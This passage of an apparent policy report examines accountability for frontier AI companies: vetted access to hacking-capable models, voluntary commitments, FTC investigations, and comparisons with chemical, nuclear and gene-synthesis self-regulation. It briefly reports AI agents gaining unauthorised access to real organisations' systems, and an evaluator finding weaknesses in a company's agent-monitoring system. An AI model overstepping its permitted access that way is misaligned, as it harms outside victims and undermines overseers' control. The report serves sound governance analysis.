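After approval, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" only if it sees activity that violates its policies, but it alone decides whether that happened, and it promises no warning or hearing. A firm could lose its main tool halfway through a client's project because an automated check wrongly flagged an authorised attack. The firm might sue for breach of contract, and courts in California and some other places expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith. That requirement would help more against an invented violation than against an honest mistake, and the firm would probably lose the client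 before the court ruled.

A company has good reasons to suspend a user immediately and keep some of its evidence secret. If someone is using a stolen account to attack a hospital, the company must cut off access within minutes, and telling the user what triggered the alarm would help them avoid it next time. An outsider could still review the decision later and see the evidence in confidence.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers an independent appeal in its published access rules. Social media users in the EU have more protection. If a platform closes their account, the Digital Services Act lets them take the dispute to a certified body outside the company, although that body's decision does not bind the platform.

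### When leaked access harms someone

Suppose criminals steal a bank's access to a Mythos model and use it to break into a clinic. The clinic has no contract with Anthropic, so it has no right to an explanation under the programme's terms. It may not know that the attackers used an AI model, because most of the evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

An episode in the summer of 2026 shows how much victims depend on a company's willingness to investigate itself. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and publishing the result, but it searched only after a competitor's disclosure.

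A court is the most powerful forum available to the clinic. It can award damages, order the company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. But the clinic would have difficulty blaming Anthropic for someone else's crime, and it might also find American courts reluctant to award damages for negligence that caused only financial loss. An injured patient might therefore have a better case than a clinic that lost a month's income.

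Before anything goes wrong, an insurer that sells liability cover to an AI company could demand to see how the company vets users, and charge more if the vetting was poor. But the insurer would base the premium on the claims it expects to pay. If an attack did $1 billion of damage and the victims had a 5 percent chance of recovering it, the insurer would expect to pay $50 million, and the other $950 million would not affect the premium. Insurance can therefore strengthen the incentive that liability law creates, but it does little where victims cannot win in court.

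### Have companies kept their voluntary promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft, and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for 16 companies, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions. They agreed on 75.6 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

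| Company | Share of the 30 questions answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten. Membership may have helped, but the Forum's members are also the companies with the most staff to do this work and write about it.

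Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Vetted access depends heavily on this protection, because anyone who steals the weights can use the model without approval. Eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

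A company could score zero in this study and still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its weights well without disclosing how, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. In places, though, the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did other things that worked against it, and the average of 92.2 percent for labelling AI-made sound and images includes companies whose models produce neither. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53 percent. The study does show that, well over a year after most companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

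In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. Rost points out that no outside review followed, because nobody was responsible for holding one.

By 2026 a few outsiders had been able to examine what companies do as well as what they publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two cases. In March a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In the summer, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken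 into Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine some of the technical data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The METR visit to Anthropic provides more informative evidence than a search for documents, which could have established that Anthropic had a monitoring system but would not have found the gaps in it. However, neither visit audited the company's promises or examined how it chooses who may use its models.

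### When a company rewrites its own rules

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that its security for such a model had to stop fewer kinds of insiders. Rost notes that observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, but that no outside body could demand a justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise on risk, citing less careful competitors. That August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework while deciding whether to release Astra.

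The companies may have been right each time. Rules written before a model exists will contain mistakes, and a company that could never correct them would waste money on precautions that protect nobody. Anthropic also publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can compare the versions.

The timing is harder to defend. A borrower who could rewrite the loan agreement a week before each payment would never default, but the lender would have little reason to rely on the agreement. A company could reduce suspicion by applying a looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to test and keeping the old rule for the model that made it inconvenient.

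### Testers who can lose their access

Government testers come closest to being an independent body that companies answer to for their technical claims. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill.

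In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1 (Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the institute until the US government had examined them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official explained that the developers were "American companies". In October the White House reportedly withdrew the request, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

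The interruption lasted only weeks, but the models came out during that time. A tester who gets a model a month after its release can still warn users but can no longer influence the launch. Rost adds that if a company declines to share a model, nobody has to tell the British Parliament or the public. The institute can, however, download and test open-weight models without asking anyone.

Testers who work inside a company depend on it even more. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these testers agree their access rights in advance, report publicly at least quarterly and keep editorial control. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrassed it, and the testers would tell readers if a deletion affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the company ignored would go to its board and, as the system matures, to a government body. These terms would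 give the public an explanation and an independent judgement, but someone else would still have to impose any consequences.

### Staff who speak out

Employees often know about a problem long before regulators do. On 9 September 2026, news broke that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently.

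The order of events suggests that the criticism had some effect, though Amodei may already have been planning the announcement. Hubinger could also say this and keep his job, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But when someone resigns to question a decision, the company loses a critic who understood its systems, and the person who leaves can no longer see whether anything has changed.

Companies can also penalise criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition. California's SB 53 now forbids large developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical risks who report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires an anonymous channel for internal reports. These protections cover catastrophic risks and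 breaches of the act, so they would do little for an employee who thinks the company has wrongly refused a rural hospital.

### Boards and investors

A board can question a chief executive in private and dismiss them, so it formally meets all of Bovens's conditions. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the episode shows a company's charter cannot enforce itself.

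The board barely explained its decision to the public, which made the decision harder to defend, so the case is weak evidence that no board could restrain an AI company. But it shows that a board's legal power may have little effect if the staff and investors side with the chief executive.

Investors also have power over AI companies, which constantly need money. Rosenbacke and colleagues want large funds to ask each company who can stop a release, and to publish which companies answer. But investors have mostly paid for speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed deals for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors who helped pay for it will want to know why a model is late at least as much as whether it is safe. They also lose nothing when a company wrongly turns away a small utility, though they would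 lose money if a scandal hurt the company.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC can compel a company to answer, which testers, staff and investors cannot do. News of its investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies came on 30 September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation followed criticism over security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

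Two weeks later the agency sent both companies formal demands for documents, which Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relayed a source's account that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing material and privacy policies. The same source said it also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

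The request for marketing material suggests how the FTC could enforce voluntary promises. If a company advertised that it checked every user of a dangerous model, but its records showed that it had skipped half the checks, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive, even though no law required the checks.

This power also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. It is far easier to show that a company broke a promise to "review every flagged conversation within 24 hours" than a promise to "take safety seriously." If the FTC enforces promises strictly and nobody requires companies to make them, their lawyers will advise them to promise less. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove it. Companies are unlikely to volunteer such precise commitments under strict enforcement unless the government or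 their customers insist.

The FTC is also a poor forum for refused applicants, because a bad decision can harm them even if no one deceived them. Its independence is in doubt too. Gadinis points out that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026. The FTC might question a company on good terms with the White House more gently than one that had quarrelled with it.

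### Decision registers and governance maps

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a first step that a company could take alone. Before each important decision, it would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse it. Later it would add the outcome. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that names the person who decided but keeps the names of internal critics confidential. The company would also publish a *governance map* showing who can stop a release, who can overrule them, and who must be told if that happens.

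A register would fill the gap in what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about internal disagreement. It would show, for example, when an executive had overruled staff who warned against admitting a partner. It would also be cheap and would not reveal how to build a better model.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. A record that can't lead to correction or penalty gives the public an explanation but no accountability. Staff might add objections after the decision to make it look as though someone had listened. A map of who holds power also shows outsiders whom to pressure.

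A surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The company official who approves users for a hacking model would face a similar temptation. If they approved a hospital that then leaked its access, a register of approvals would tie their name to any disaster that followed. If they refused the hospital and criminals later broke into it, few people would connect the two events. A register of approvals alone would therefore encourage refusals, so it should also record refusals and how many of them the company later reversed.

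The proposal draws on fifty older practices, from football referees to quarantine, which show that the idea is familiar but not that it would work for AI. Three of its authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

The paper's second step would give the supervisor the power to stop a release, under a contract with the company. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that no supervisor depended financially on the company it was watching. But a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, so the paper argues that the arrangement would eventually need a law.

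### Independent standards and audits

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would keep the companies' internal procedures and add outsiders to check them. He thinks these procedures can have real effects. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and once led the company to refuse to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. In his view, the companies still need a common written standard and auditors who verify that each company has met it. He wrote in September that California had just registered inspectors but had no definite standard for them to apply.

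Gadinis takes accounting as his model. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. It remained a kind of club until the American securities regulator refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became independent of the industry that funded them, with full-time members who had given up their posts at firms. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. He thinks a similar body for AI could be expert and international without answering to the White House.

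The club took 28 years to become independent, and did so because it wanted something from a regulator. For the proposal to work, AI companies would need a similar reason to submit to audits, such as a rule that governments buy only from audited developers. Audits can also be unreliable. Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public body to inspect auditors.

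An AI company's auditor would also have less to measure than an accountant, who can compare a company's stated cash with its bank balance. The AI company's auditor could check whether reviewers for an access programme had looked at every passport and followed the published criteria, but would have no comparable figure to show that 100 million affected users was the right threshold for early access. An audit would have caught a reviewer who ignored the rules, but the small country's water utility would still lack early access because the rules themselves put it at a disadvantage.

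### Licensed private verifiers

Under another proposal, called *regulatory markets*, the government would set the goals, license private verifiers and require each AI company to hire one. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea in 2019. A United Nations scientific panel listed it among its options in September 2026. Verifiers could pay competitive salaries and update their tests faster than a ministry can. The government would need to understand only the verifiers' methods and results.

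Companies might choose the most lenient verifier. If five verifiers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, a company that could approach them one after another would have a 41 percent chance of getting approval, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. A verifier known for strictness would also lose customers to the others.

The government could prevent this by assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose, and by withdrawing the licence of any verifier that repeatedly missed serious problems. Both measures require officials who can recognise a bad verification. The American aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the safety assessment of its own 737 MAX, and did not recognise how dangerous a new control system was until two crashes had killed 346 people.

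## Have industries succeeded in governing dangerous technologies themselves?

The nuclear power industry has probably governed itself successfully, but it was supported by an insurer and a federal regulator. The American chemical industry's main safety programme failed to cut its members' pollution, although it may have prevented accidents. Companies that make DNA to order adopted strict rules before any government required them to, but outsiders can hardly check how well the companies follow those rules.

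### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. According to Nash, trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

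The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes its ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. For example, members had to work towards an "ongoing reduction" of waste but chose their own targets, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices.

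Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to a federal register, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for its size and type.

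Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out, and afterwards they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on little data, because few companies joined or left during the period. The evidence that members did no better than outsiders is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worse.

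The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the pace of the cuts increased among non-members and not among members. Without non-members for comparison, the programme would have looked like a great success.

### Why a code without penalties attracts poor performers

Suppose a clean company and a dirty one are each deciding whether to join an association with a safety code. Membership protects a company's reputation, and the dirty company benefits more from that protection because campaigners and regulators are more likely to target it.

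| | Clean company | Dirty company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a better reputation | $2 million | $6 million |
| Membership fee | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of meeting the code | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| Net gain from joining if nobody checks | $1 million | $5 million |
| Net gain from joining if the association enforces the code | $0.5 million | −$5 million |

If nobody checks, both companies join and neither spends anything on following the code. The dirty company gains more from joining, so it is more eager to join. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and they call its failure to clean up after joining *moral hazard*. Customers then learn very little from membership, which may even help a bad company hide among good ones.

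Enforcement keeps the dirty company out of the association but does not make it cleaner. The company would join and clean up only if membership were worth more than $11 million, the fee plus the cost of meeting the code. The reputation that comes with membership is worth $6 million, so other benefits would have to be worth more than $5 million. An insurer could make up the difference by refusing to cover non-members.

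King and Lenox's comparison could still mislead if the companies that joined differed in some hidden way from those that did not. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relied on companies that own several plants. In an example from their earlier working paper, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join the programme, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. Comparing many such plants with similar non-members isolates the effect of membership, as long as companies do not also use what they learn at the pressured plant to clean up their others.

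By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Plants in the study were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year on average, so the increase offset between three and four years of progress. The exact figure deserves some caution because the working paper, which used fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution relative to a plant's size, and found increases of 7 to 9 percent only in some versions of the analysis. No version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

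The same economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or about 15 percent from the same starting point. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

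Both results may be right. An explosion destroys a company's equipment, injures its workers and puts its name in the news, so the company has good reason to copy a safer procedure it hears about at an association meeting. It has less reason to cut routine emissions, because most of the harm from them falls on the neighbours.

From 2005, members had to let outside auditors certify them, but this seems to have changed little. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without the waste falling. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect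 on accidents.

After Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of similar companies much less than before, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, which describes King's later research. Investors apparently trusted the programme although its members had not improved their performance. This is an awkward precedent for AI companies' voluntary promises, because it shows that an industry can repair its reputation without behaving better.

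### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the public about every reactor in the country. Nine months later, the companies that ran them founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the classic account by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes companies that had acted independently until they realised that one badly run plant could put them all out of business.

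After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil drilling. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported in 2011 that INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team of about 20 people studied a plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other nuclear companies. The staff on loan therefore knew how a good plant runs, and they took home ideas for their own plants.

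INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At a dinner with other guests, INPO named only the plants with the top grade.

A bad grade also makes insurance more expensive. Nuclear companies insure their own plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they jointly own and which charges less for plants with good grades. The insurer requires a company either to belong to INPO or to show that it has equally good oversight. As of 2011, no company had left INPO, and the commission expected that the insurer would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did. This financial pressure corresponds to the $5 million that was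 missing in the chemical example.

Claims by the public are covered differently, but with a similar effect. The newsletter writer Reddy explains that under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every operator has to contribute if claims from a major accident anywhere in the country exceed the private insurance. An operator in Georgia therefore has a direct financial interest in how well a competitor in Pennsylvania trains its staff.

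The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The response from Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, did not satisfy them, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other companies learned that executives who ignored INPO could lose their jobs.

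INPO's formal penalties are milder. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) lists conversations with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and finally suspension. If INPO discovers that a company has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. INPO also shares more with the insurer, which in 2011 could only view the grades but can now obtain copies of the evaluation reports.

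Automatic emergency shutdowns at American reactors have fallen sharply since the 1980s, and workers are exposed to less radiation. INPO reports that the typical plant can now produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output over time, and that far fewer plants receive low grades. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the industry as an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

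It is harder to tell how much of this INPO achieved. Every American operator joined, so nobody can compare members with outsiders as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. Operators also had other reasons to improve, because the NRC tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island and companies earn more when their plants run without interruption. INPO itself awards the grades it cites as evidence of progress.

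Peer inspection has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the main layer of steel in part of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had visited the plant for years. In 2003, INPO introduced special visits to look for this kind of damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both organisations of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

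INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly to inspectors. Nuclear companies are therefore accountable to one another for their grades, but the public has to rely on the NRC for information about plant safety.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear startups were reluctant to join INPO. A company that has not yet built a reactor has less to lose from an accident at another company's plant, and may resent rules written by established competitors.

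### Gene synthesis: a contest between two codes

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences customers send them. The sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, so a company that never examined its orders might help someone build one. To prevent this, companies *screen* orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

In 2008, the International Association Synthetic Biology, a group of mostly German companies, began to write a code of conduct for screening DNA orders. Software would flag suspicious orders and a human expert would examine them. The next year two larger competitors, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method in which software would only compare orders with a fixed list. Their proposal did not win, even though it would have saved companies the expense of experts.

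The proposal to screen orders without human review lost. The association adopted its code in early November 2009. About two weeks later, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other companies in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol also required human review. Stephen Maurer, a legal scholar at Berkeley who studied the episode, credits large drug companies, which did not want a scandal over a careless supplier and bought enough DNA to influence suppliers.

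A supplier with high fixed costs is especially vulnerable to this pressure. Suppose it has yearly sales of $10 million, fixed costs of $7 million and other costs of $2 million, for a profit of $1 million. If a drug company that accounts for 15 percent of its sales carried out a threat to leave, the supplier would lose $1.5 million in sales but save only $0.3 million in costs, turning its profit into a loss of $0.2 million. If an expert costs $200,000 a year, the supplier will hire one to keep the customer.

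The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. That is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but a criminal needs only one careless supplier. Customers expect confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check the orders to see what screening has caught.

The best public test had a discouraging result. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. Because the orders were disguised, the test does not show that companies ignore openly suspicious ones, but a terrorist would also try to deceive the suppliers.

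The suppliers have cooperated well on at least one new problem. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft published evidence that AI could redesign toxic proteins to get past screening software. They had first warned the consortium and the software's makers, who improved several of the tools. Security researchers often handle software flaws in much the same way, keeping the details private while the flaw is fixed.

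American law has added less to this screening than once seemed likely. A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Screening orders from privately funded customers was still voluntary in early 2026, when Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it.

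### What separates success from failure?

The nuclear industry had advantages that the chemical industry lacked. King and Lenox point to its few companies, limited competition and strong regulator, and suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from well-informed outsiders. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly emphasises outside pressure, impartial checks and a way to update the rules. Together with the gene synthesis case, these findings suggest five conditions for effective self-regulation.

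| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Gene synthesis | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No, about 1,500 | Yes, 22 members of INPO | Partly | Partly |
| Visible conduct | Partly, through public emissions data | Yes, to inspectors | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Shared losses | Reputation | Reputation and insurance | Reputation | Reputation |
| Expulsion that hurts | No | Yes | Partly, through customers | No |
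| Credible public threat | Partly | Yes | Weak | Partly |

These ratings are judgements, and three industries are too few to establish how much each condition matters. Nuclear power met all five conditions, so its success does not show whether all were necessary.

Self-governance is easier with few firms, because a small group can agree on rules and notice who breaks them. Only a handful of American companies build the most capable AI models, fewer than the number of nuclear operators. But a Chinese open-weight model matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British government's tests within months, and its developer has no reason to follow rules set by American companies. Foreign developers matter more in AI than in nuclear power because an open-weight model is available everywhere, while an unsafe reactor in another country doesn't make American reactors less safe.

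**Visible conduct** is a larger problem. Outsiders can see when an AI company launches a model and can test how it behaves, but they cannot see whether the company checked its users properly, how it protects the weights, or what its most capable model is doing inside the company. An INPO inspector can watch a reactor crew respond to a simulated emergency, but no competitor's engineer has a comparable right to watch OpenAI's staff approve a customer. AI companies would also worry much more than nuclear companies about revealing trade secrets. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported the same worry among oil companies, whose technology varies more than that of nuclear plants.

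AI companies already share some losses, because an accident at one can turn the public against them all, a risk that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares to Three Mile Island. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation in September 2026 supports this, since the agency questioned several AI companies about safety at once. But no law makes Anthropic pay when someone misuses an OpenAI model. An AI company might even gain customers from a competitor's scandal, whereas a nuclear operator could not benefit from a competitor's accident if the government shut down every reactor of the same design.

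The AI industry clearly fails on *expulsion*. No company needs to belong to an industry body to buy chips, rent computing power, get insurance or sell a model. This would change if the large cloud providers refused to serve non-members.

The *public threat*, meaning the threat of government action, has grown since April. The European Commission can now fine companies and press them to withdraw a model, but European officials have few people to assess the riskiest models. The American states cannot stop a model's release. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, can close a plant before an accident, and it knows the plants well enough to recognise a bad one.

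Demanding customers can also partly replace a strong regulator, as in gene synthesis. This may work less well in AI. A drug company loses almost nothing if its DNA supplier checks orders carefully, while a penetration tester loses time whenever a model refuses a legitimate request. People who download an open-weight model for free are not customers, so they cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere. Banks and governments have more influence and could buy only from companies that allow outside inspections.

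### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Lawfare calls Elon Musk's xAI the only major developer outside the forum, but this leaves out Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and dangerous capabilities. For example, if Anthropic discovered a way of wording requests that defeated the safeguards of several companies' models, it could warn OpenAI and Google before criminals learned of it. Companies have good reasons to share these warnings because each member gains from the ones it receives, much as chemical companies gained from learning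 how to prevent explosions.

The Forum also published technical reports in 2025 on how developers test models for dangerous abilities, design safeguards and work with outside assessors. These reports can help companies that want to be careful, and they describe common practice for regulators. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copied their models' abilities by training on the models' answers. This work protects the members' business and may also limit the spread of copied models that lack the originals' safeguards.

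None of this gives the Forum power over its members. According to Lawfare, it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. It does not send inspectors to member companies or read out each company's safety grade to the other chief executives. An expelled company would lose access to meetings and shared warnings but could keep selling the same models. The remaining members would also lose that company's warnings, which gives them a reason not to expel it.

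Lawfare proposes to turn the Forum into something like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA writes binding rules, which a federal agency must approve, and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. It therefore has the enforcement power that Responsible Care lacked. A domestic body of this kind would still have no authority over foreign developers.

A more modest approach would start with what the Forum already does. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on aviation and nuclear power to make five recommendations for industry groups such as the Forum and two for national regulators. Including both seems sensible, because INPO worked best at Peach Bottom when its knowledge of the plant supported the NRC's power to close it.

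### What competition law allows

The law might prevent the Forum's members from holding back dangerous models together, even if they all wanted to. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between American companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic could lawfully decide on its own to withhold Mythos Preview. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to sell such a model for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and none of the companies would have to fear losing business by waiting. A court could treat their agreement as an unlawful restriction of supply.

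The companies would probably reply that they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A professional society had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors may not justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that only Congress can make that exception.

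This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. If competitors could agree on delays whenever they cited the public interest, some would delay the safety measures instead of the dangerous products.

European law leaves more room for agreements with public benefits. In 1999, the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, because customers would save electricity and everyone would benefit from less pollution. But in 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement to strengthen safeguards looks more like the first case, while an agreement that nobody would offer stronger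 safeguards than the others looks like the second.

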